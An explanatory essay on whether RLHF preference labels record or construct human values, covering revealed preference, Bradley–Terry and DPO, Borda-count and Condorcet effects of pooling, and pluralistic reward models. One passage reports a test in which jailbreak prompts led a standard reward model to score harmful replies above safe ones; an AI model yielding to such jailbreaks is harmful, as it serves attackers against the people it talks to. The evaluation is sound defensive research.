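# Whether human preference data record people's values or construct them

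## What preference data are, and what it means to record or construct a value

Preference data are people's judgements about which of two or more outputs from an AI system they like better. Developers of language models collect these judgements in very large numbers and train their models to produce more of what people chose. Because the judgements come from people and often concern tact, fairness or politics rather than fact, researchers commonly describe the resulting model as aligned with human values. That description assumes that the judgements captured values people already had. The alternative is that asking people to choose, their act of choosing, and the later processing of their answers helped to construct those values.

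In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same message and picks one. Annotators are people whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the AI company OpenAI, includes two answers to a parent who wants help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". Answer A gives general advice and a short sample speech with a blank for the family's belief. Answer B, which is far longer, tells the parent to begin with unconditional love and offers wording for each age group. It has two versions for teenagers. One affirms that love between two men or two women is as real as any other, and the other explains that the family's faith keeps sex for marriage between a man and a woman. If the annotator picks B, the dataset gains a row with the parent's message, the two answers and a label marking that B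 beat A. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the message, the answers and the label are typically all that an analyst can observe.

### Label, preference and value

A label may reflect a preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. The preference may in turn rest on a value, which is a standard or concern, such as honesty, fairness or fidelity to a religious teaching, that a person can use to judge many options and give reasons. But a bored annotator can click without preferring anything, and a person can prefer the shorter of two poems without appealing to any such standard.

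Suppose two parents annotate the comparison above. One thinks same-sex relationships are fully legitimate and picks B for its affirming script. The other holds the traditional religious view and picks B for the traditional script. Their values are opposed, but their labels are identical. A third annotator who simply likes long answers gives the same label. People who share a value can also choose differently. Two parents who care above all that the child feels safe may disagree because one finds the scripts reassuring and the other expects a nervous parent to read them out stiffly. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking alone in their example could be explained by length, nuance, specificity or confidence. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) attributes the problem to the format itself, since an ordering of options doesn't represent why anyone holds it.

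One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In the study behind CoVal, which OpenAI first described in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt. They then rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Some criteria with positive average ratings conflicted. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for Islamic context. The standards people state also predict only loosely which answer an individual will choose. In a follow-up with 982 people, a score that Hitzig and colleagues computed from the criteria identified a rater's preferred answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the error comes from disagreement between raters, since the score pools the whole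 crowd's criteria, and the answers were also close rewrites of one another.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) also cautions that the "chosen" answer in a dataset is often not a correct answer, only one that the annotator found better than the alternative on the screen; both may be wrong. Lambert adds that papers do not always distinguish between two meanings of "value": a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment.

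### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for using labels to shape a model's behaviour, and Lambert divides it into three steps. After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 base model adds George W. Bush, then stray facts about senators, gambling law and the calendar. In the first step, developers therefore train the model on examples of questions with good answers until it responds to a request instead of continuing it.

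Next, annotators compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to the labels. This second model gives any answer a single score, which is higher when it predicts that people would prefer the answer. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. In the last step, the language model writes many answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to judge answers during this step because the reward model scores them instead, so whatever the labels captured or failed to capture affects answers that no annotator saw.

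RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code, and many teams replace some or all human labels with judgements from other AI models. Human preferences matter most where answers can't be checked. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Anthropic's Claude and one by OpenAI's ChatGPT. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no right answer. Without a right answer, it is also hard to tell whether a label correctly records the annotator's preference.

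### Revealed preference

The practice of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to states of mind. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded the oranges beside them, she reveals a preference for the apples. The theory also requires her choices to be consistent, so she must not buy the oranges on another day when she could afford the apples. When a person's purchases pass tests of this kind, an economist can construct a utility function, a rule that assigns every option a number so that the person always appears to choose the affordable option with the highest number. The economist can do this without assuming that the numbers exist in the person's head.

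Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a psychological reading of preference now seems to dominate. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) names the two positions. Behaviourists take preferences to be constructs that redescribe behaviour, whereas mentalists, including Dietrich and List, take them to be real phenomena that underlie behaviour, as electrons underlie instrument readings. A strict behaviourist thinks a label cannot misreport a preference, because there is no separate preference behind it, and can ask only whether a person's labels form a consistent pattern. A mentalist treats the label as evidence about the person's mental state, and thinks this evidence can be misleading. Anyone who says that a dataset contains human values is therefore assuming mentalism, even if unintentionally.

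Alignment researchers adopted the inference from choice to preference and extended it to values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace the use of preferences in RLHF to revealed preference theory, and in particular to the premise that an observer can infer people's values or goals from their behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls a cluster of such views "preferentist", including the view that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, distinguish premises that have theoretical backing in some discipline from those that practitioners merely rely on. They put the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values in the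 second group.

The analogy with shopping is also weaker than it looks, because the shopper pays for the apples and eats them, while the annotator will not have the conversation with the child and loses nothing by picking the worse script. Economists usually contrast revealed preferences with stated ones, and a label is at least as much like a stated preference, since a person reports, on request, which of two things is better, often for somebody else's use. Lambert and colleagues, following the economist Amartya Sen, point out that "what do I want?" and "is X better than Y?" are different questions even for ordinary choices.

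### How often preferences stand in for values

Smart and colleagues audited the literature to see how common the substitution is. They began with four heavily cited papers: the 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, two Anthropic papers on helpful and harmless assistants, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. They searched for work from 2016 to 2024 that cites these four and found 576 papers. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors then read each paper and scored it on a rubric of thirteen questions, most of which offered two opposed answers and a "not applicable" option.

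By their count, 82% of the papers used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. They scored 90% as treating values as measurable, which the rubric defines as quantifiable with negligible loss of precision. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87% of the papers, yet 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. These figures are compatible because a researcher who treats a click as a preference, and a preference as a value, can measure values without defining them.

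The 82% describes influential work that followed from the four starting papers, and it probably overstates the share for alignment research as a whole. All four concern human feedback or the assistants that Anthropic and OpenAI built with it, so papers that cite them will lean towards preferences. The sample also ends in 2024, before efforts such as CoVal to collect reasons along with rankings. The scoring was less consistent than it first appears. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between scorers of around 85%, but the rows of their table range from 51% to 89% and average about 70%. Agreement was higher on the two questions that matter most here, at 85.5% for preferences against principles and 88.8% for measurability. However, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47 and 0.54 on those questions, which is moderate. It was 0.22 on whether a paper defines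 values at all, so the 79% is less reliable than the 82%.

The audit is itself a set of labels, which a handful of people produced by choosing between options written for them, and it reports that they may have applied different criteria. The broad finding still holds, since 82 against 9 is a wide gap. But it describes what researchers do, and some of them use preferences as a stand-in for values without believing that the two are the same. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, OpenAI's 2022 paper says that its model was aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's own labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

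### Record, evidence or creation

Preference labels can stand in for people's values only if certain assumptions hold. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the measurement model that RLHF assumes: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures it, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the statistical version of this model, in which one answer in each pair has a fixed probability of being preferred to the other, and disagreement is noise around that probability.

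On the record account, the annotator had the preference before being asked, and the label records it. Annotators make mistakes, but the mistakes are random, and enough labels will average them out. The same question worded differently would have drawn the same answer.

On the evidence account, the annotator already had values but had not ranked these two answers, and the question helped her form a ranking from those values. Suppose she is a parent who cares about both warmth and brevity. She picks B when asked which answer is more supportive, but A when asked which is more useful to someone with five minutes to spare. Both labels reflect something true about her, but interpreting either one correctly requires knowing which question she was asked.

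On the creation account, the annotator's prior attitudes did not determine a preference, and answering produced the one that the label records. If that preference lasts, the label became accurate when the annotator clicked. Answering may also produce no preference. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the matter a non-attitude, and a label of this kind records nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues rank these cases by strength of signal: none from non-attitudes, a partial signal from preferences constructed on the spot, and the strongest from genuine preferences. They acknowledge that the boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is blurry, and they draw it by content. An annotator has no plausible basis for a preference about a routine greeting but has several for one about a contested political question.

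A distinction from the logic of preference makes the accounts more precise. Someone who has never compared A with B has a gap in her preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of gap. In the first, what she already cares about determines the ranking once she reflects. She then discovers her preference, and the record account holds in a modest form even though she had never put the ranking into words. In the second, her existing attitudes allow more than one ranking, so something else, perhaps the wording or the order of the answers, determines which one she reaches. In the third, she cannot rank the options because she cannot weigh them on one scale. For example, a person may be unable to say whether losing the Giza pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

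An interface can extract a label whether an annotator has a settled conviction or no real preference. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* compares a five-point scale whose midpoint means "about the same" with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one response. Developers then usually reduce the graded answer to "chosen" and "rejected", which records a settled conviction and near indifference the same way.

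Each account can be true of different comparisons in the same dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, plausibly meet the conditions for a record. For example, few people construct a preference for a correct sum over an incorrect one. The dispute is about prompts like the parent's, where values matter most and annotators are least likely to already have a ranking.

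### Where construction can happen

Values can be constructed in the annotator's mind, a process psychologists have studied for decades, but the instructions and material annotators receive also matter. Lambert and colleagues note that developers generally tell annotators in detail which styles or values to prioritise, and ask whether professional annotators follow those instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, their labels may faithfully record the developer's values rather than their own. OpenAI acknowledges that its pre-selected prompts shaped the feedback in its public survey, and that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

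Pooling can construct something new even if every annotator reports a settled preference perfectly, because a reward model combines their preferences into a single ordering that may match no one's. CoVal shows the same effect in written criteria. Hitzig and colleagues had language models, with human review, rewrite and merge the participants' criteria into a short list for each prompt, keeping up to four that were highly rated and compatible. Under the list for the parent's question, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The traditional parent who chose B would reject the second requirement, and a strict believer in neutrality might question whether the two are compatible. The researchers say that these short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among their participants.

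Values can also be constructed later, when people use the finished system. Lambert and colleagues ask how regular conversation with RLHF-trained models affects users' moral judgements, and cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl. They treat the size of such effects as an open question. Any effects would feed back into the data, because companies also collect labels from ordinary users, for instance by showing two answers side by side in a chat. If a user's taste in moral advice came partly from an earlier model, their label may accurately record a preference that earlier labels helped to construct.

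## How many people's judgements become one reward model

Even when every label accurately records a settled preference, the labels do not determine how a developer should combine them into one scoring function. Someone chooses the questions, answers and annotators, and someone later decides what to do when annotators disagree. These decisions can change which answer scores highest even if nobody's opinions change.

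### Building the dataset

Whoever supplies the prompts for a preference dataset determines the topics on which the model will learn what people like. Developers generate prompts with language models, take them from ordinary use, or pay people to write them. In an early interface that Anthropic used for Claude, the annotator talked with the model and then chose between two versions of its reply, so one person supplied both the prompt and the label. Inspired by the researcher John Schulman, Lambert asks whether different people should write the prompts and choose between the replies, since someone who has just stated an opinion may favour the reply that agrees with it.

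A language model then writes the candidate answers. The developer picks the model, and according to Lambert, the labels are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Annotators can therefore express preferences only among answers that such a model tends to write. If neither answer to the parent in CoVal had included a script for a religious family, no label could have shown that some parents wanted one.

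A data company usually recruits, selects and schedules the annotators. Lambert outlines a small contract of about $500,000 over six weeks. The company delivers labels in weekly batches, and the developer expects to discard more of the early data while the two sides work out what they want. The standard for a good label is therefore partly decided after labelling has begun.

Developers may also choose to collect more data from some people than from others. Slides from Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a hypothetical AI assistant that learns to help with peer review from 5,000 conference reviewers. If its designers collect more data from people who write long reviews, they will get more data from senior professors with light teaching loads and less from postdocs who review at midnight. Long reviews may reflect spare time as much as expertise, and the same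 problem can arise wherever a developer selects annotators by visible output.

The developer and the data company also agree on written instructions, and different instructions can lead to opposite labels for the same pair of replies. In Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF, one set of labels marks the more helpful and honest reply, and another marks the more harmless one. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its training data show which reply won but not which instruction the annotator was following.

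The interface determines what an annotator can report. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets people declare a tie, while other interfaces force a choice. Some developers collect a separate rating for each answer and build the comparisons afterwards. UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings came from AI models, pairs the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. When a person ranks four answers, as CoVal's participants did, a developer can split the ranking into six pairwise labels. Splitting it is harmless only if the person would have ordered any two of the answers the same way without seeing the other two.

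After collection, the developer's engineers usually reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". If several annotators judged the same pair, the engineers must also decide how to handle disagreement. They can keep every label, average them, take a majority vote or drop contested pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects take the majority vote and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. The engineers also choose, less visibly, how much weight each person gets. If each label counts once, a person who produces a thousand labels has a hundred times the influence of a person who produces ten. According to the Stanford slides, weighting each person equally instead makes the estimates less stable, because they depend more on people who supplied little data.

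### What developers disclose

Outsiders know the outline of these steps but few of the details. Lambert wrote in late November 2026 that the balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models was unknown. No developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public collections of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Much of the evidence about pooling judgements therefore comes from mathematics and public datasets rather than from the companies whose models most people use.

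Many developers use AI-generated labels, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced for Claude, a language model reads two answers together with a principle drawn at random from a written list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then uses that choice as it would a person's. The people who wrote the principles and those who trained the judging model therefore decide which answers are preferred.

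In academic tests, AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, though some studies get the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise, but not of a bias that the judging model repeats in every label. Some AI judges, for instance, are biased toward their own answers. Developers generally feed both kinds of label into the same formula.

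### One score for each answer

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by one point it is 73%, and by two points 88%. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network until its scores fit the labels. For each label they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

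$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

A model's loss on a label is about 0.1 if it gave the chosen answer a 90% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, mainly by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, enough to reverse their order where the model had favored the rejected answer.

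The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that pairwise data identify rewards only relative to one another, so a developer must either fix a zero point by convention or read the scores as a ranking. The zero point is also arbitrary for each prompt separately, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. If a poem about a goldfish and advice to a parent both score 3, the labels are no evidence that people like them equally, because nobody compared the two.

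The formula also assumes that each answer has one position on one scale, regardless of who is judging and which other answers are being compared. This assumption lets it describe a population's preferences among ten answers with ten numbers, even though the answers can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders. But it also rules out patterns that real judges may show. The Stanford slides mention a reviewer who finds a decent paper mediocre after reading an exceptional one, and another who loses patience with borderline papers as the workload grows. A Bradley–Terry model can treat such shifts only as noise.

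Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, dispenses with the separate reward model but keeps the assumption. In RLHF's last step, developers reward a language model for high scores and penalise it for drifting from a reference model, usually the version they had before this step. A constant, $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty. Mathematically, the ideal result is a model $\pi$ that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

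$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when one solves for the gap between two answers' scores:

$$r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}} = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

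DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the resulting loss. Lambert stresses that the method still learns a reward model, which is implicit in how far the language model has moved from its reference. DPO can therefore have the same problems as a separate reward model when people's preferences do not fit on one scale.

### Seven people and three answers

Suppose seven people rank three answers, a, b and c. Four rank them a, b, c. Two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. The developer collects all seven people's judgements on each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for b, −0.20 for a and −1.02 for c.

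| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 4 of 7 | 57% | 45% |
| a over c | 4 of 7 | 57% | 69% |
| b over c | 6 of 7 | 86% | 74% |

A majority prefers option a to each of its rivals, but the reward model gives option b the highest score. The model predicts that 55% of people prefer b to a, when only three in seven (about 43%) do. More labels from the same population would not correct this, because the model is already fitted to everyone's complete and error-free ranking.

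The fit fails because no single scale matches these people's preferences. On a single scale, the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, and in the Bradley–Terry formula, adding gaps means multiplying odds. The odds are 4 to 3 that a person prefers a to b, and 6 to 1 that a person prefers b to c. Together they imply odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, that a person prefers a to c, but the actual figure is 57%. The fitting procedure still returns scores, but they miss each of the three shares by 12 percentage points.

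Giving each answer a single score can hide disagreement between people. If one person ranks three answers a, b, c from best to worst, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Social choice theorists, who study ways of combining individual preferences into collective decisions, call this a Condorcet cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

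### Pooled fitting and the Borda count

The result with seven people follows from a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator was or which instruction they were following. They prove that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters place it above the others. In the example, b wins 9 of its 14 individual comparisons, a wins 8 and c wins 4.

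Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof, which uses calculus. At the best fit, no small change in any one answer's score lowers the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. It follows that each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Answer b, for example, has predicted rates of 55% and 74%, which average 64%, or 9 in 14. An answer's average predicted rate always rises with its score, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

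For their theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume an ideal case with unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. They also add a small penalty on large scores so that there is a unique best fit. Halpern and colleagues allow some answers to appear more often than others. The Borda count then becomes an average weighted by how often each competing answer appears.

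The winner can change when the conditions change. If the developer compared a with b more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, a would come first. It would also come first if c had never been a candidate, since only the 4-to-3 vote between a and b would remain, so the presence of c, an answer almost nobody likes, determines which of the other two wins. If the engineers took a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the result would instead follow Arthur Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win and also puts a first.

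Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of other answers under standard Bradley–Terry fitting. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. A developer who adopts it must choose how to measure similarity, and so must decide when two answers mean the same thing.

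Real reward models also fall short of the ideal because they compute every score from shared parameters, so changing the score of one answer shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that combine fixed features of each answer linearly. It shows that the fitted model can score one of two answers higher even though every annotator prefers the other, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

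Some results are more favourable to pooling. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The example does not meet that condition, because all seven people judge every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled fitting ranks answers by their average benefit to people when disagreement has the same size and shape for every answer. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to treat disagreement as noise.

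It is also not obvious that b is the wrong winner, since nobody ranks it last, while three of the seven people rank a last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates over sharp disagreement. That may suit an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, though critics say it rewards blandness. Reasonable people disagree about voting rules, but a developer who adopts the standard loss has picked one, perhaps without knowing it. Leike and colleagues (2018), quoted by Lambert and colleagues, described learning from feedback as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" given enough data. The Borda theorem counts against this, because more data from the same seven people would only confirm b's lead.

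Voting rules also affect what people have reason to report. If two of the four people who favour a had dishonestly put b last, a would have won. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid annotators who see a few comparisons and don't know other people's labels could hardly gain from doing so, but an organised group rating a public chatbot might.

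Accounting for how strongly people feel is harder. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose AI assistant helps students apply to college. Most customers are well off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority can't afford college without it. Each comparison counts equally, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. The researchers prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues add that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, though two per person can under mild assumptions.

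### Pooling verdicts and pooling reasons

Besides asking people for an overall ranking of answers, developers can ask for their reasons, as OpenAI did in CoVal. Many developers now train models on rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion. Criteria provide more information than a ranking alone, but combining different people's criteria creates a separate problem.

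Suppose three annotators agree that an assistant should send an answer only if it is both accurate and kind, but they disagree about whether a particular answer is both.

| | Is it accurate? | Is it kind? | Should the assistant send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgements are inconsistent even though each annotator's are consistent. By majority, the answer is accurate and kind, and accurate and kind answers should go out, but this one should not. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma. It is the best-known problem in the theory of judgement aggregation, which studies how groups can combine their members' opinions on connected questions. Pettit and Christian List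 proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent collective answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives everyone equal weight, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

A developer can avoid this inconsistency by pooling some of the columns and deriving the rest. If the developer trains on overall preferences, which pools the last column, the assistant withholds the answer. If the developer trains on a rubric that reflects the majority view of each criterion, which pools the first two, the assistant sends it. Even if all three annotators reported their views perfectly, the group's verdict depends on which question the developer put to the vote, so there is no group verdict for the data to record until someone chooses a procedure.

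The situation is common because people often see good and bad in the same answer. In a recent US–German study, participants judged 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well.

### An experiment on scales and disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to test how choices about pooling people's ratings change the trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a language model without safety filtering, so many were objectionable. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

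The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on differently processed versions of the toxicity ratings, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs. To test the effect of the scale, they collapsed the five points to three (disagree, neutral, agree) or to two, dropping the neutral ratings. Training on the five-point version lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 on average, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. All three versions came from the same answers, so the differences come from processing and not from how people respond to different scales.

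The treatment of disagreement mattered more.

| How the researchers combined ratings of the same response | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while majority voting leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 pairs, and unanimity would leave about 260 pairs. The researchers don't say in the main text whether they equalised these numbers. The amount of data is less likely to explain why averaging also did much better than majority voting, since both leave at most one rating per pair.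 If one rater in three finds a response very toxic, that rating changes the average but may not change the majority vote.

The experiment is good evidence that changing only how ratings are processed can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that keeping every rating represents people better. Another AI model scored the toxicity of the responses, and a larger fall in toxicity brings the trained model closer to the raters who objected most. Where raters disagree about whether a response is toxic at all, a low score may be desirable for safety without matching the group's overall view.

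The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal, so even a reward model trained only on women's ratings would have to pool conflicting judgements.

Reward models also match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to questions from US opinion surveys, converted each model's scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation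 of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and those with less formal education. The comparison cannot show whether the annotators caused this pattern, because each reward model began as a language model with leanings from its earlier training, and developers built these seven to score chat responses, not survey answers.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

Some researchers build reward models that do not reduce everyone's judgements of an answer to a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version predicts the average score and the spread. An answer that everyone moderately likes can have the same average as one that people either love or hate, but the divisive answer has a wider spread.

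They tested the method on HH-RLHF, with its two sets of instructions. Differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained this version on helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data was evidence of a conflict, found without any information about who followed which instruction. The researchers then judged each answer by the first percentile of its range of possible scores, reasoning that an answer with a very low possible score had probably failed one of the two standards. They tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25% of cases. The best distributional model did so in 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful replies.

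This is a real gain, but someone still has to decide how to use the range. Ranking by the average lets large groups outweigh small ones, while ranking by the first percentile lets the people who dislike an answer most almost veto it. A wide range can also arise either because two groups hold opposed values or because the same people judge differently from one day to the next, and anonymous labels look alike in both cases. In the HH-RLHF test, the conflict came from the instructions and need not have involved any difference in values.

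Personalised reward models keep track of who gave each label. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) starts from a small set of scoring functions shared by the whole population and describes each person by the weight they give each one. Other researchers have found that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. When a user sends a prompt, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Because the vote is a separate step, outsiders can inspect and change it, which they cannot easily do when the loss function pools the judgements. To track changes in people's values, Freedman proposes periodically asking new participants some of the original questions and adding their models to the jury.

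The system is a proof of concept with simulated annotators, and Freedman reports that the make-up of the jury and the voting rule can substantially affect the outcome. Someone must still choose the prompts, the candidate answers and the people. The method also fits each person's weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, so it assumes a single scale for each person instead of one for the whole population. It also assumes that each person has a stable ranking for the weights to capture.

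Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the scale. As Halpern and colleagues describe in their review, it trains a language model to produce answers that a random member of the population would prefer, at least half the time, to those of any competing model. For the seven people, it would pick a. For the three people in the Condorcet cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time, so the disagreement would still show in the model's behaviour. This is also a voting rule, and it can leave a large minority with the answer they like least. In the first example, three of the seven people rank a last.

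Finally, suppose that personal reward models captured all seven rankings exactly. Freedman's experiments compare four voting rules: plurality, in which the option with the most first places wins; instant-runoff, which eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes; Copeland's rule; and the Borda count. Given these seven models, a wins under the first three rules and b wins under the Borda count.

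## When a label counts as a record of a preference

The previous example assumed that all seven people had complete rankings. Real annotators may not have a ranking, in which case no voting rule can recover one. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that measurement validity, the degree to which a procedure measures what people say it measures, comes before any question about combining labels.

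### What a record requires

The psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets this standard because the air has a temperature before anyone measures it, and warming the air raises the reading.

By the same standard, a label records a preference for answer A only if the annotator already preferred A and chose it for that reason. A label can match the annotator's preference without recording it. For example, an annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will sometimes click the one she prefers, but she would have clicked it even if she had preferred the other.

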